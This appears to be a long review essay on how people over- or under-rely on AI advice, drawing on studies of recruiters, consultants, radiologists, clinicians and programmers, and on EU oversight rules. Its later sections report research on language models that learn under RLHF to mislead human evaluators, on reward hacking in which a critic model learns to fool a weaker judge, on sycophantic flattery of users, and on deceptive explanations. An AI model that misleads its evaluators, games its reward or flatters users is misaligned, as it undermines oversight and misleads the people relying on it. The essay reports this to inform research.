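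The model's assumption about effort also fits the experiment badly. Recruiters without AI were right only 72% of the time, so making them more attentive could not have brought them close to the 85% that the better AI achieved alone. Firms may still want attentive recruiters because, as Dell'Acqua notes, applicants can tailor their CVs to score well with screening software, and a person might notice. His experiment had no such applicants, so it could not show whether recruiters with the better AI would have missed them.

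### Consultants with GPT-4

In 2023, 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), about 7% of those who do not manage others, took part in a much larger experiment. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) compared consultants who had no AI with others who had GPT-4, then one of the most capable models. A third group had GPT-4 and also got videos and documents on how to write good prompts.

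About half of the consultants worked on a new shoe for a neglected market. Their 18 tasks included proposing ideas, dividing customers into groups and writing a press release. The researchers had checked in advance that GPT-4 could do such tasks well. The other half used a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders to advise an imaginary chief executive on which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything necessary, but the interviews included details that changed the answer. The researchers had designed this case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong if a consultant simply pasted in the material.

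| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with prompting advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shoe tasks** | | | |
| Quality (1–10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Time to reach the last task | 84 minutes | 61 minutes | 65 minutes |
| **Brand case** | | | |
| Correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Time spent | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Persuasiveness and coherence (1–10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

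GPT-4 made consultants faster and better at the shoe tasks, and those who had done worse on an earlier task without AI gained the most. On the brand case, it made them faster but less accurate. Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the limit of what AI can do a "jagged frontier" because tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on either side of it.

The consultants had good reasons to take care. The top 20% would have their performance reported to their supervisors, and the bottom 5% would lose a form of recognition that affected their annual bonus. A senior BCG manager told the researchers that the firm does not count consultants' hours as long as they deliver on time. Yet consultants with GPT-4 finished the brand case seven to 11 minutes sooner than those without it, and some could presumably have found the answer in the interviews if they had kept reading.

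Advice on prompting slightly improved the shoe work but did not help on the brand case. The group that received it did worse there than the group with GPT-4 alone, although that difference may be due to chance (p = 0.08).

Graders who had not seen the correct answer rated how clear, coherent and persuasive the brand recommendations were. Even among consultants who chose the wrong brand, those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it. In a consulting firm, a senior colleague would normally read a recommendation before it reached the client. If the colleague judges it partly by how persuasive it is, GPT-4 could make errors harder to catch in that review too.

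The experiment shows that experienced, well-paid consultants can do worse at familiar work when they have an AI that they are free to ignore. It cannot show how often this happens, because the researchers chose one case that they expected GPT-4 to get wrong. No consultant did both the shoe tasks and the brand case, so we do not know whether success with the first would have made them trust the AI too much on the second, as might happen in a real project that contained both. Dell'Acqua and colleagues also note that any task may move inside the frontier when a new model comes out, so the brand case is not evidence of what current models cannot do.

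Field studies of people using language models in their own jobs and businesses also find that the benefits vary. Dell'Acqua and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues of customer support workers, in which AI mainly made the less skilled workers more productive and did little for the most skilled. Otis and colleagues found the opposite pattern among small business owners in Kenya. Owners who were already doing well benefited from an AI's advice, while those who had been struggling tended to do worse when they followed it.

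The difference in the work may explain these results. A support worker deals with many similar problems, so a good answer for one customer is probably good for the next. A business owner has to judge which suggestions suit their own shop, and someone who is poor at running a business may also be poor at choosing advice about it. But the two studies differ in many other ways, and productivity and profit do not measure how often people accepted wrong answers.

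### Ten months with radiologists

In both experiments, the researchers chose the task and the amount of work. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, instead studied 40 radiologists doing their normal work at a large American teaching hospital. Starting in January 2019, they observed the radiologists for more than 500 hours over ten months, took notes on over 1,000 diagnoses and conducted 33 interviews. The radiologists often explained their reasoning aloud because they were training students and junior doctors.

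Three radiology departments each had an AI tool, one for lung cancer, one for breast cancer and one for the bone age of children who were growing slowly. The radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the AI's result, which came without an explanation. In most cases the two differed in some way. All three departments had a positive attitude to AI, but only the lung specialists regularly used their tool's results in their final diagnosis.

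When the lung tool circled a spot a radiologist had not noticed, the radiologist would zoom in, scroll through the neighbouring layers of the scan, change the contrast and look at the patient's older scans. One radiologist checked three such spots this way, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. The department valued the tool enough that when it failed to load one afternoon, another radiologist contacted the technician twice and set the case aside while she waited.

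The breast specialists each saw more than 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes per patient. Their tool often marked spots that they had already judged harmless, such as old scars. They usually glanced at these marks and moved on. "It's not worth my time to evaluate it," one of them said.

The bone-age specialists had an easier task, comparing an X-ray of a child's hand with textbook pictures for each year of age. Their tool gave more precise ages than the whole years they used, such as 11 years and 8 months, but they could not tell which bones it had based these on. When they disagreed with it, they looked at the same X-ray and textbook again, learned nothing new and usually kept their first answer. In published tests, the tool had agreed with radiologists in over 95% of cases, but only on whether a child's bone age was normal, so those results were little help in resolving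 a difference of a year.

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that three things made the difference: whether the AI's results could reduce the radiologists' uncertainty, how much time they had, and how much other evidence they could consult. This fits the cost-benefit account of checking. A radiologist can investigate a circle on a lung scan because the scan has many layers, but a single X-ray offers no similar way to test a bone age. The maker of the bone-age tool could have helped, since the underlying technology could show which parts of the X-ray had influenced the result, but the hospital's version lacked this feature.

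Accountability also affected how the radiologists used the AI. A breast specialist explained that a radiologist who found something worrying could not decide against a biopsy just because the AI had marked nothing, since the radiologist would still be responsible if it turned out to be cancer. The AI could therefore easily give the breast specialists more to check but could rarely save them work.

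This kind of observation picks up things that experiments and software records usually miss. The breast specialists' attitude to AI was much like that of their colleagues, and they were set apart partly by having three minutes for each patient. A manager looking at a record of clicks might have concluded that both departments were using the AI, because the breast specialists opened its results just as the lung specialists did. An experimenter who measured how often the breast specialists changed their minds might have called them averse to algorithms.

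Fieldwork has its own weaknesses. The departments differed in their patients, images, tools and workloads, so we cannot tell which of these mattered most. The study also covered only one wealthy teaching hospital, which may not be typical. The researchers usually could not find out whether the doctor or the AI was right. In one case, a radiologist called a patient back because of a spot that the AI had not marked, and a colleague who saw the new images judged it harmless. Trusting the AI might have spared the patient a second visit, but nobody could be sure without following her health for years. For the same reason, we cannot say whether the breast specialists were under-relying on their tool or sensibly ignoring a poor one.

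The study raises doubts about buying AI to save time. In all three departments, radiologists spent extra time on the AI's results, even in simple cases. Lebovitz and colleagues warn that managers who believe a seller's promises of efficiency may give staff less time per case. Staff would then be less able to examine the results, and more likely to accept them all or ignore them all.

### What employees say they do

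Few employers let researchers observe their staff for months, so much of the evidence on everyday use comes from surveys. One of the largest is a 2025 survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. About two thirds of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without checking its accuracy. More than half said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI.

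These figures suggest that unchecked use is common, but they do not measure over-reliance. An employee who once accepted an AI's spelling correction without checking it could truthfully answer yes to the first question, and so could one who never checks anything. Some unchecked use is also sensible, as in the earlier example of the museum's closing time.

Self-reports can understate or overstate the mistakes that AI causes. People may not want to admit carelessness, especially if their employer forbids the tool they used. They also cannot report mistakes they never noticed, and people who don't check the AI's output will notice fewer. For example, a consultant who chose the wrong brand in the BCG experiment would probably have said in a survey that GPT-4 had been a great help. But people may also blame the AI for mistakes they would have made anyway.

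### Human oversight as a legal duty

In the European Union, many employers will be subject to legal rules on checking an AI's output. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, companies that supply high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names.

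These rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including AI used in employment. For AI built into products, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The Luxembourg industry federation FEDIL lists human oversight among the postponed duties. The rules would therefore cover software that screens job applicants from December 2027, and AI in medical devices, including some radiology tools, from August 2028. A separate duty remains in force, requiring organisations that supply or use AI to take measures to support their staff's understanding of it.

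The main objection to Article 14's wording is that being aware of automation bias may not change what people do. Warning the students in Skitka's flight simulator did not prevent the bias, and neither did the training that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed. Awareness is also hard to enforce, because an inspector can check that a company put a warning on the screen or held a training course, but not whether employees had the bias in mind as they worked.

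Article 14 also mentions only over-reliance, not the opposite error of rejecting good advice. The recruiters who overruled a nearly infallible AI needed encouragement to follow it more, rather than a reminder about automation bias. An overseer can meet every requirement about being able to override the system and still make decisions less accurate by rejecting its good advice.

Awareness is only one item on the Act's list. A supplier could also help people interpret a system's output by showing the evidence behind it, as the bone-age tool could have done. The Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give the people overseeing them the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Support could include enough time to look into a disagreement, which the breast specialists probably needed more than a warning, but the Act sets no minimum time.

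## Does expertise protect people, and does reliance erode it?

The EU's rules assume that competent, trained people can notice when an AI system is wrong. Researchers have tested this most often in medicine, by giving doctors advice that contains deliberate errors. They have also begun to study whether doctors who work with AI for months become worse at working without it.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

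In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) and placed each in a standard BI-RADS category, which indicates how likely cancer is. For each image, they saw a suggested category that they believed came from an AI system, although the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

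| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column is an estimate for the final 40 mammograms, based on the other two columns. Someone who copied every suggestion without looking at the images would have got 70% right. The most experienced radiologists did about as well, and the others did worse. All three groups followed many of the wrong suggestions, but they also departed from almost a fifth of the right ones.

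Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was. In a clinic, such errors would tend to cause unnecessary tests rather than missed cancers.

The radiologists never read the images without AI, so the fall from 82.3% to 45.5% may include mistakes they would have made anyway. The same may be true of the 80% figure from Shaw and Nave's puzzles. Sánchez (2026) adds in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of the medical evidence, that the AI's 12 errors in 40 cases is a far higher rate than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the readings.

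Sánchez also describes a smaller study that did include unaided readings. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without prompts and 39% with them. Missing cancers when the AI didn't mark them is an error of omission, like those Skitka's students made when their aid failed to alert them to an event. The researchers deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong, so these rates can't be used to estimate how many cancers readers would miss in ordinary screening.

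Experience offered more protection in an experiment with 20 doctors training to be radiologists. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave them 15 invented breast cases with an AI's estimate of the risk of cancer. Trainees in their first three years chose the right next step in 45.3% of cases when the estimate was misleading and 77.3% when it was sound. More advanced trainees, who had all completed a placement in breast imaging, did about equally well with misleading estimates (89.3%) and sound ones (90.7%).

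Differences between the tasks may explain why these results seem to conflict with those for Dratsch's experts. The residents read written descriptions of the images, so someone had already found and described what mattered. The misleading estimates also differed from the sound ones by at least 33 percentage points, so a doctor who knew which descriptions indicate cancer could see that a low estimate made no sense. The advanced residents gave misleading estimates a median confidence rating of 1 out of 5, while the early-stage residents gave them 3. Expertise seems to help most when the case contains clear evidence that the AI is wrong and the doctor knows how to read it.

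### Diagnosis with faulty advice

Diagnosing a patient from a written history is a more open task, and a doctor can use a language model for all of it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

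Physicians who received error-free recommendations put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those whose recommendations contained errors in three of the six cases. Their average scores on a broader measure of diagnostic reasoning were 84.9% and 73.3%. These figures appear to cover all six cases. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the rate of correct first diagnoses in those cases was about 29 percentage points lower, twice the overall difference.

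Some of that gap reflects the benefit of error-free advice rather than harm from the errors, because physicians could use good advice to correct their own mistakes. The trial had no group without AI to show how many mistakes physicians would have made on their own. The course did not fully protect physicians from bad advice, but they may still have handled it better than untrained physicians, whom the trial did not include. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, even though the course had taught them about its weaknesses.

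Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, found a way to estimate how much agreement with a wrong AI is coincidence. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some consultations, the physicians saw an AI's suggestions as they talked. In the others, the researchers hid the AI's suggestions from the physicians but kept them for comparison.

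When the AI was wrong, physicians who could see its suggestions gave the same wrong answer as their first diagnosis in 55.8% of cases, compared with 38.8% for physicians who could not see them. Most of the apparent over-reliance may therefore have come from cases that were misleading for both doctors and the AI. The 17-point difference between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.09), though the study had so few physicians that it could easily have missed a real effect.

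The AI helped overall. Physicians who saw it included the correct diagnosis among up to three possibilities in 74.6% of consultations, compared with 62.3% without it. The cases were deliberately difficult, and physicians without the AI could not look anything up, as they could in a real clinic. The study lists Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant, among its affiliations.

Bad advice from people can mislead doctors too. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. This suggests that some over-reliance on medical AI is part of a general difficulty with judging advice when the answer is uncertain.

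### Did explanations help clinicians?

Explanations often failed to help laypeople notice an AI's mistakes. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations would help hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states do so. As The Hospitalist reports, participants read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone.

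Some predictions came from a standard model and others from a systematically biased one. McKnight's Senior Living reports the results as changes from the clinicians' 73.0% accuracy without AI.

| Predictions | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations explicitly showed that the AI was using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Yet clinicians who saw the explanations recovered only about two of the lost points, a difference that could be due to chance. To benefit, a clinician had to recognise that bone density was a poor reason to diagnose a lung or heart condition, and then find the right diagnosis without the AI.

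The biased predictions harmed clinicians' performance much more than the standard ones helped it. These figures suggest that clinicians without explanations would do no better with AI than without it if about one in five predictions came from the biased model, and that the threshold would be about one in three for clinicians with explanations. The second estimate is shaky because the effect of the explanations was so uncertain. Below these thresholds, clinicians could still benefit overall from an AI that sometimes misled them.

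### What happens with real patients?

The largest trial with real patients, MASAI, had a much better result than the experiments with planted errors, in which researchers chose how often the AI would be wrong. It randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's breast-screening programme to standard reading by two radiologists or to AI-supported reading. Sánchez reports that AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers found between screenings were no more common with AI support (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76), so there was no sign that it led to more missed cancers.

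The Swedish radiologists may still have shown automation bias and missed some cancers because the AI did not mark them, even though the programme as a whole found more. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many women received treatment for a cancer that would never have harmed them.

In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked more directly for signs that doctors were adopting an AI's judgements. Their trial included 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Two thirds of the patients spent about three and a half minutes answering a chatbot's questions before they saw the specialist. The chatbot then produced a report with the patient's history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests, which specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading. Consultations took 3.14 minutes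 for patients who had used the chatbot alone and 4.41 minutes for those who had not used it.

To find out whether specialists were adopting the chatbot's output, Tao and colleagues trained a program to tell from a specialist's notes whether the patient had used the chatbot. The program did little better than guessing. The numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments in the notes also did not differ significantly between patients who had used the chatbot and those who had not. The researchers consider this compelling evidence that the specialists did not directly adopt what the chatbot wrote.

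The result is evidence that the specialists did not copy the report wholesale or order many more or fewer tests. But the researchers showed the report only on the patient's phone, so the specialists could not paste it into their notes. A hospital that put the same text into its records system might get a different result.

The analysis also could not detect a doctor who accepted wrong advice and wrote it up in their own words. Suppose the chatbot wrongly suggests asthma for one patient and heart failure for another, and the specialist accepts both suggestions. Both diagnoses will also appear in the notes of patients who never used the chatbot, because some of them have these conditions. A program that looks for differences between the two sets of notes would find nothing unusual.

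Comparing each report with the same patient's notes does not settle the question. The two agreed on the diagnosis in 66.7% of cases and disagreed in 2.8% to 5.7%, depending on the area compared. In the remaining cases, the doctor had written nothing to compare. High agreement could mean that the chatbot was usually right, that the conditions were easy to recognise, or that the doctors followed it. Cusacovich and colleagues could separate these possibilities because they also knew what the AI would have suggested to physicians who did not see its advice. Tao and colleagues had no such comparison and did not independently establish which diagnoses were correct.

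There are signs that the reports did influence the specialists. Of the 72 who found the chatbot useful for their decisions, 63 named its preliminary diagnoses as one of its most valuable features. This reliance may have been entirely appropriate, but we cannot tell from the trial what these doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

### Do doctors lose skill?

Bainbridge warned in 1983 that manual skill fades when people only watch a machine. The best-known evidence of this with medical AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel, including adenomas, which can become cancerous. An AI system can draw a box around suspected growths as the camera passes. In one trial that Sánchez describes, such a system raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

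Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres began using AI routinely. Sánchez reports that 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 unaided examinations (28.4%) in the three months before the change, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients.

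The study did not randomly assign endoscopists to use AI, so other changes over the same period may explain the fall in detection. The later patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, or the detection rate may have varied with the season. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors they had measured, but they could not adjust for unmeasured ones. The endoscopists might also have kept their skills but been less thorough when the AI was off, for example because they had come to see those examinations as less important.

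Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such fall in Norway. Their 13 endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted examinations in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp (growth) of 5 mm or more, whether or not it was an adenoma.

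| Examinations that found a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After the AI was gone, neither group differed significantly from how it had started. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing may explain the contrast with Poland. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped. They also cite an eye-tracking study in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance when they had AI. If doctors get used to waiting for a box and look around less, the habit might carry over to the next unaided examination but fade once they stop using AI altogether, which would make it a lapse of attention rather than a lost skill.

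Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegians never relied on the system. It did not measurably help them find more polyps, and doctors who ignore its boxes have no reason to lose skill. The experienced group's results are also compatible with a modest decline, from 28% to about 23%, or with a small improvement. The inexperienced endoscopists were still learning during the study, which lasted more than a year for many of them, so ordinary practice could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations after the AI was removed.

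Even if the Polish result is correct, an endoscopist with AI may still find more adenomas than they did before AI. The loss of skill matters when the system is unavailable, and when it misses something the doctor would once have seen.

### Skills that people never learn

Trainees who use AI from the start may never develop the skills that experienced workers risk losing. Van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, distinguishes losing existing competence from an "inhibition to upskilling", in which people miss the practice they need to become competent. For example, a trainee psychologist who sees an AI's diagnosis before examining a client may never learn to come up with alternatives.

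Pedersen and colleagues had expected that a system which repeatedly pointed out polyps would teach inexperienced Norwegian endoscopists to see them, so that the gain would last after the system was removed. The endoscopists did perform better while the AI was on, but after it was removed there was no measurable gain once the results were adjusted for differences between patients. Their better performance with the AI was therefore not a sign that they were learning from it.

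Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how AI assistance affects learning in a randomised experiment with 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers. The participants completed coding tasks using a Python library they did not know, half of them with an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. Those who had used the assistant scored about 50% on average, and the others about 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding and fixing errors in code. The assistant did not make people significantly faster at the tasks.

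One likely reason is that people without the assistant ran into more errors and had to work out what had gone wrong. Among those who used the assistant, people who asked it to explain concepts tended to do better on the quiz than those who had it write or repair the code. But participants chose how to use it, so the more curious or capable programmers may have been the ones who asked for explanations. The experiment covered one short session, so it shows that people learned less that day but doesn't show whether they would still know less after months on the job.

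Other evidence that AI weakens thinking is less convincing. Van Zyl cites a study of 666 people in which those who used AI tools more often scored lower on critical thinking. That could be because AI use weakens critical thinking, or because people who dislike hard thinking use AI more. He also describes an experiment at MIT in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker connections between brain regions than people who wrote from memory, and then wrote less well without the model. Van Zyl takes this as evidence of lasting changes in the brain. But we would expect less brain activity from someone who is doing less of the work, and lower activity during the task does not show whether the change lasts.

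### Which loss matters more for catching errors?

An endoscopist who has become less watchful still knows what an adenoma looks like. If the AI puts a box around a harmless fold of tissue, she can probably recognise the mistake. She is more likely to miss an adenoma that the AI has not marked, because nothing prompts her to look at it. Fading vigilance should therefore lead mostly to errors of omission. A trainee who never learned to recognise adenomas is likely both to accept wrong boxes and to miss adenomas that the AI has not marked.

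Never acquiring a skill is therefore probably the more serious problem for catching an AI's errors. The early-stage residents in Turkey saw the same descriptions as their advanced colleagues but had moderate confidence in estimates that those colleagues dismissed. They knew too little to check the AI well, although this was because they were earlier in their training, not because of AI. Nobody has yet followed trainees long enough to find out whether those who learn with AI catch fewer of its errors once they are specialists.

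It may also be harder to notice. Sánchez proposes that hospitals regularly test how well clinicians work without AI. For experienced doctors, such tests could reveal a fall like the one in Poland, because the hospital could compare their results with earlier ones. A doctor who has always worked with AI has no such earlier results, so the hospital would have to compare her with colleagues who trained without it, which is possible only while enough of them remain.

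## How easily can AI systems mislead people?

A doctor's ability to catch an AI's error depends on both how much she knows and how convincing the error is. AI systems can mislead people in at least four ways, only one of which requires anyone to want to change people's minds.

| | Example | Does anyone have to intend it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest error** | A chatbot invents the colour of a turtle in a film | No |
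| **Flattery learned in training** | A chatbot tells a man he was right to ignore his sister's calls, because training rewarded agreeable answers | No |
| **Output shaped to win approval** | A chatbot backs a wrong answer with invented statistics, because training rewarded answers that looked right | No |
| **Persuasion on instruction** | A political campaign tells a chatbot to argue against a new tax | Yes, whoever gives the instruction |

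*Assistive AI for Augmenting Human Decision-making* (2024) similarly distinguishes hallucinations, which neither users nor operators intend, from false content that somebody trains or instructs a model to produce. Intent here means human intent, and the experiments below do not depend on whether a language model can have intentions. Persuasion requires an intent to change minds but not to deceive, since someone who uses a chatbot to persuade may believe everything it writes.

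Marcoccia and colleagues' film questions showed how readily people accept honest errors. The other three could be harder to resist, because training or instructions favour output that people find convincing or pleasant.

### Training a model to win approval

Companies commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and the chatbot learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If people approve of some wrong answers because they look right, this process can teach the chatbot to give convincing answers even when they are wrong.

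*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two tasks. In one, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and wrote an argument for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers saw the story and the argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to judge whether it worked. They could write and run their own tests. All the evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

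| Task and source of reward | Wrong output accepted, before and after training | All judgements that were mistaken, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Stories, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Training barely changed how often the models were right. In the first row, evaluators ended up misjudging 58.5% of the answers, more than the 50% expected from tossing a coin between the two options. They tried at least as hard when judging the trained models. The readers used the full three minutes both before and after the models were trained, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

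The trained models' errors were harder to spot. Before training, a model's argument might start by supporting one answer and end by supporting the other. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more relevant. The trained models' programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator thought to write. One of these programs passed 26.8% of the official tests, while the untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%. Yet the evaluator's own tests found mistakes only in the untrained model's program.

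Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll set out to extend this work and found problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on the ICLR conference's blog. The code cut the stories to about a tenth of their average length before passing them to the language model. Chandna and colleagues estimate that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the story. The language model could therefore still learn to sound convincing, but it had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

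Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with full stories, a newer language model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while getting worse at the task. When they used the newer model with the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the model still did not gain reward while getting worse, so the original pattern may have depended partly on the older model. They tested only the setting in the middle row of the table and did not repeat the study with human evaluators.

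The evaluators did accept more wrong answers from the trained models, so that part of the original result still stands. But it is now doubtful that ordinary training would have produced those models. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that training on user feedback has already had this effect in real products. The incentive is probably strongest where raters cannot tell which answers are right. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for actual correctness, it became more accurate, and its remaining errors misled people far less often.

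Developers rarely have a list of correct answers to train on, so researchers have looked for better ways to collect human ratings. *RLHS* (2025) describes training a model on ratings given after the rater has seen the simulated consequences of the model's advice. In a study with human participants, the resulting model was more useful than one trained in the usual way.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which one AI model solved maths problems and also learned to criticise solutions, while a weaker model judged whether each solution was correct. Without criticism, the judge approved more and more wrong solutions as training went on. Adding criticism kept the judge reliable for much longer and slightly raised the solver's best accuracy, from 72.6% to 74.7%. But the critic also learned to fool the judge, by writing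 at great length, until the researchers limited how much it could write. The experiment used an AI judge, so it does not show that a critic would protect human raters.

### Flattery

People also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

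They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of these disputes and read a reply that endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored, on seven-point scales, after endorsement than after criticism.

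| | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Real dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

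In the second experiment, some participants believed a person had written the reply, and others believed an AI had. Those who thought it was from an AI trusted it less, but it changed their judgement of the dispute just as much. A warm, human-like style also made no measurable difference to participants' judgement.

These experiments did not include a neutral reply, so the differences could come from the criticism as much as from the flattery. A later experiment with 1,099 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), suggests that criticism may account for much of the difference. It compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one. After one conversation about a conflict, people who used the flattering chatbot did not blame the other person more, and they were no less willing to see that person's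 side. However, these measures are not quite the same as whether people thought they were right or ought to apologise.

It is also unclear how many people in the live chats were misled. Nobody had judged who was at fault in their real disputes, so some of them may have been right not to apologise. In the imagined disputes, the forum's verdict gives some reason to think that the person was at fault.

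Judge-advisor experiments can easily miss the effects of sycophancy, because a sycophantic chatbot agrees with the user from the start. A man who already thinks he was right to ignore his sister's calls may become certain of it when a chatbot agrees, and then see no reason to apologise.

People rated the flattering AI's replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and after the live chats they also trusted it more and were more inclined to return to it with similar questions. Cheng and colleagues note that some people called it "objective" or "fair" when it was only repeating their own view. A company that trains its chatbot on user ratings, or wants customers to come back, therefore has little commercial reason to make it less agreeable.

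### Explanations for false claims

Someone who uses an AI to mislead people can have it give reasons for its false answers. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and Groh (2024) had 1,192 people make 23,840 judgements of true and false news headlines. Some participants saw only an AI's verdict, and others also saw an explanation, which could be honest or deceptive.

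The deceptive explanations were more persuasive than the honest ones. They also increased belief in false headlines, and reduced belief in true ones, more than a wrong verdict alone did. People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were not necessarily less likely to be misled, and neither were people who trusted AI less.

People did find an explanation less credible when it did not logically support the verdict. If a headline says that a city has banned bicycles, a careful reader can see that "Many people there cycle to work" is a poor reason to believe it, even without knowing anything about the city. "The council passed the ban on Monday" would be a good reason if it were true, so the reader has to look it up. Checking the logic therefore protects people only from badly argued falsehoods, which makes it a weak defence against a capable model. When Wen and colleagues trained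 models to answer questions about stories, the models' arguments for wrong answers became more consistent.

### Persuasion on instruction

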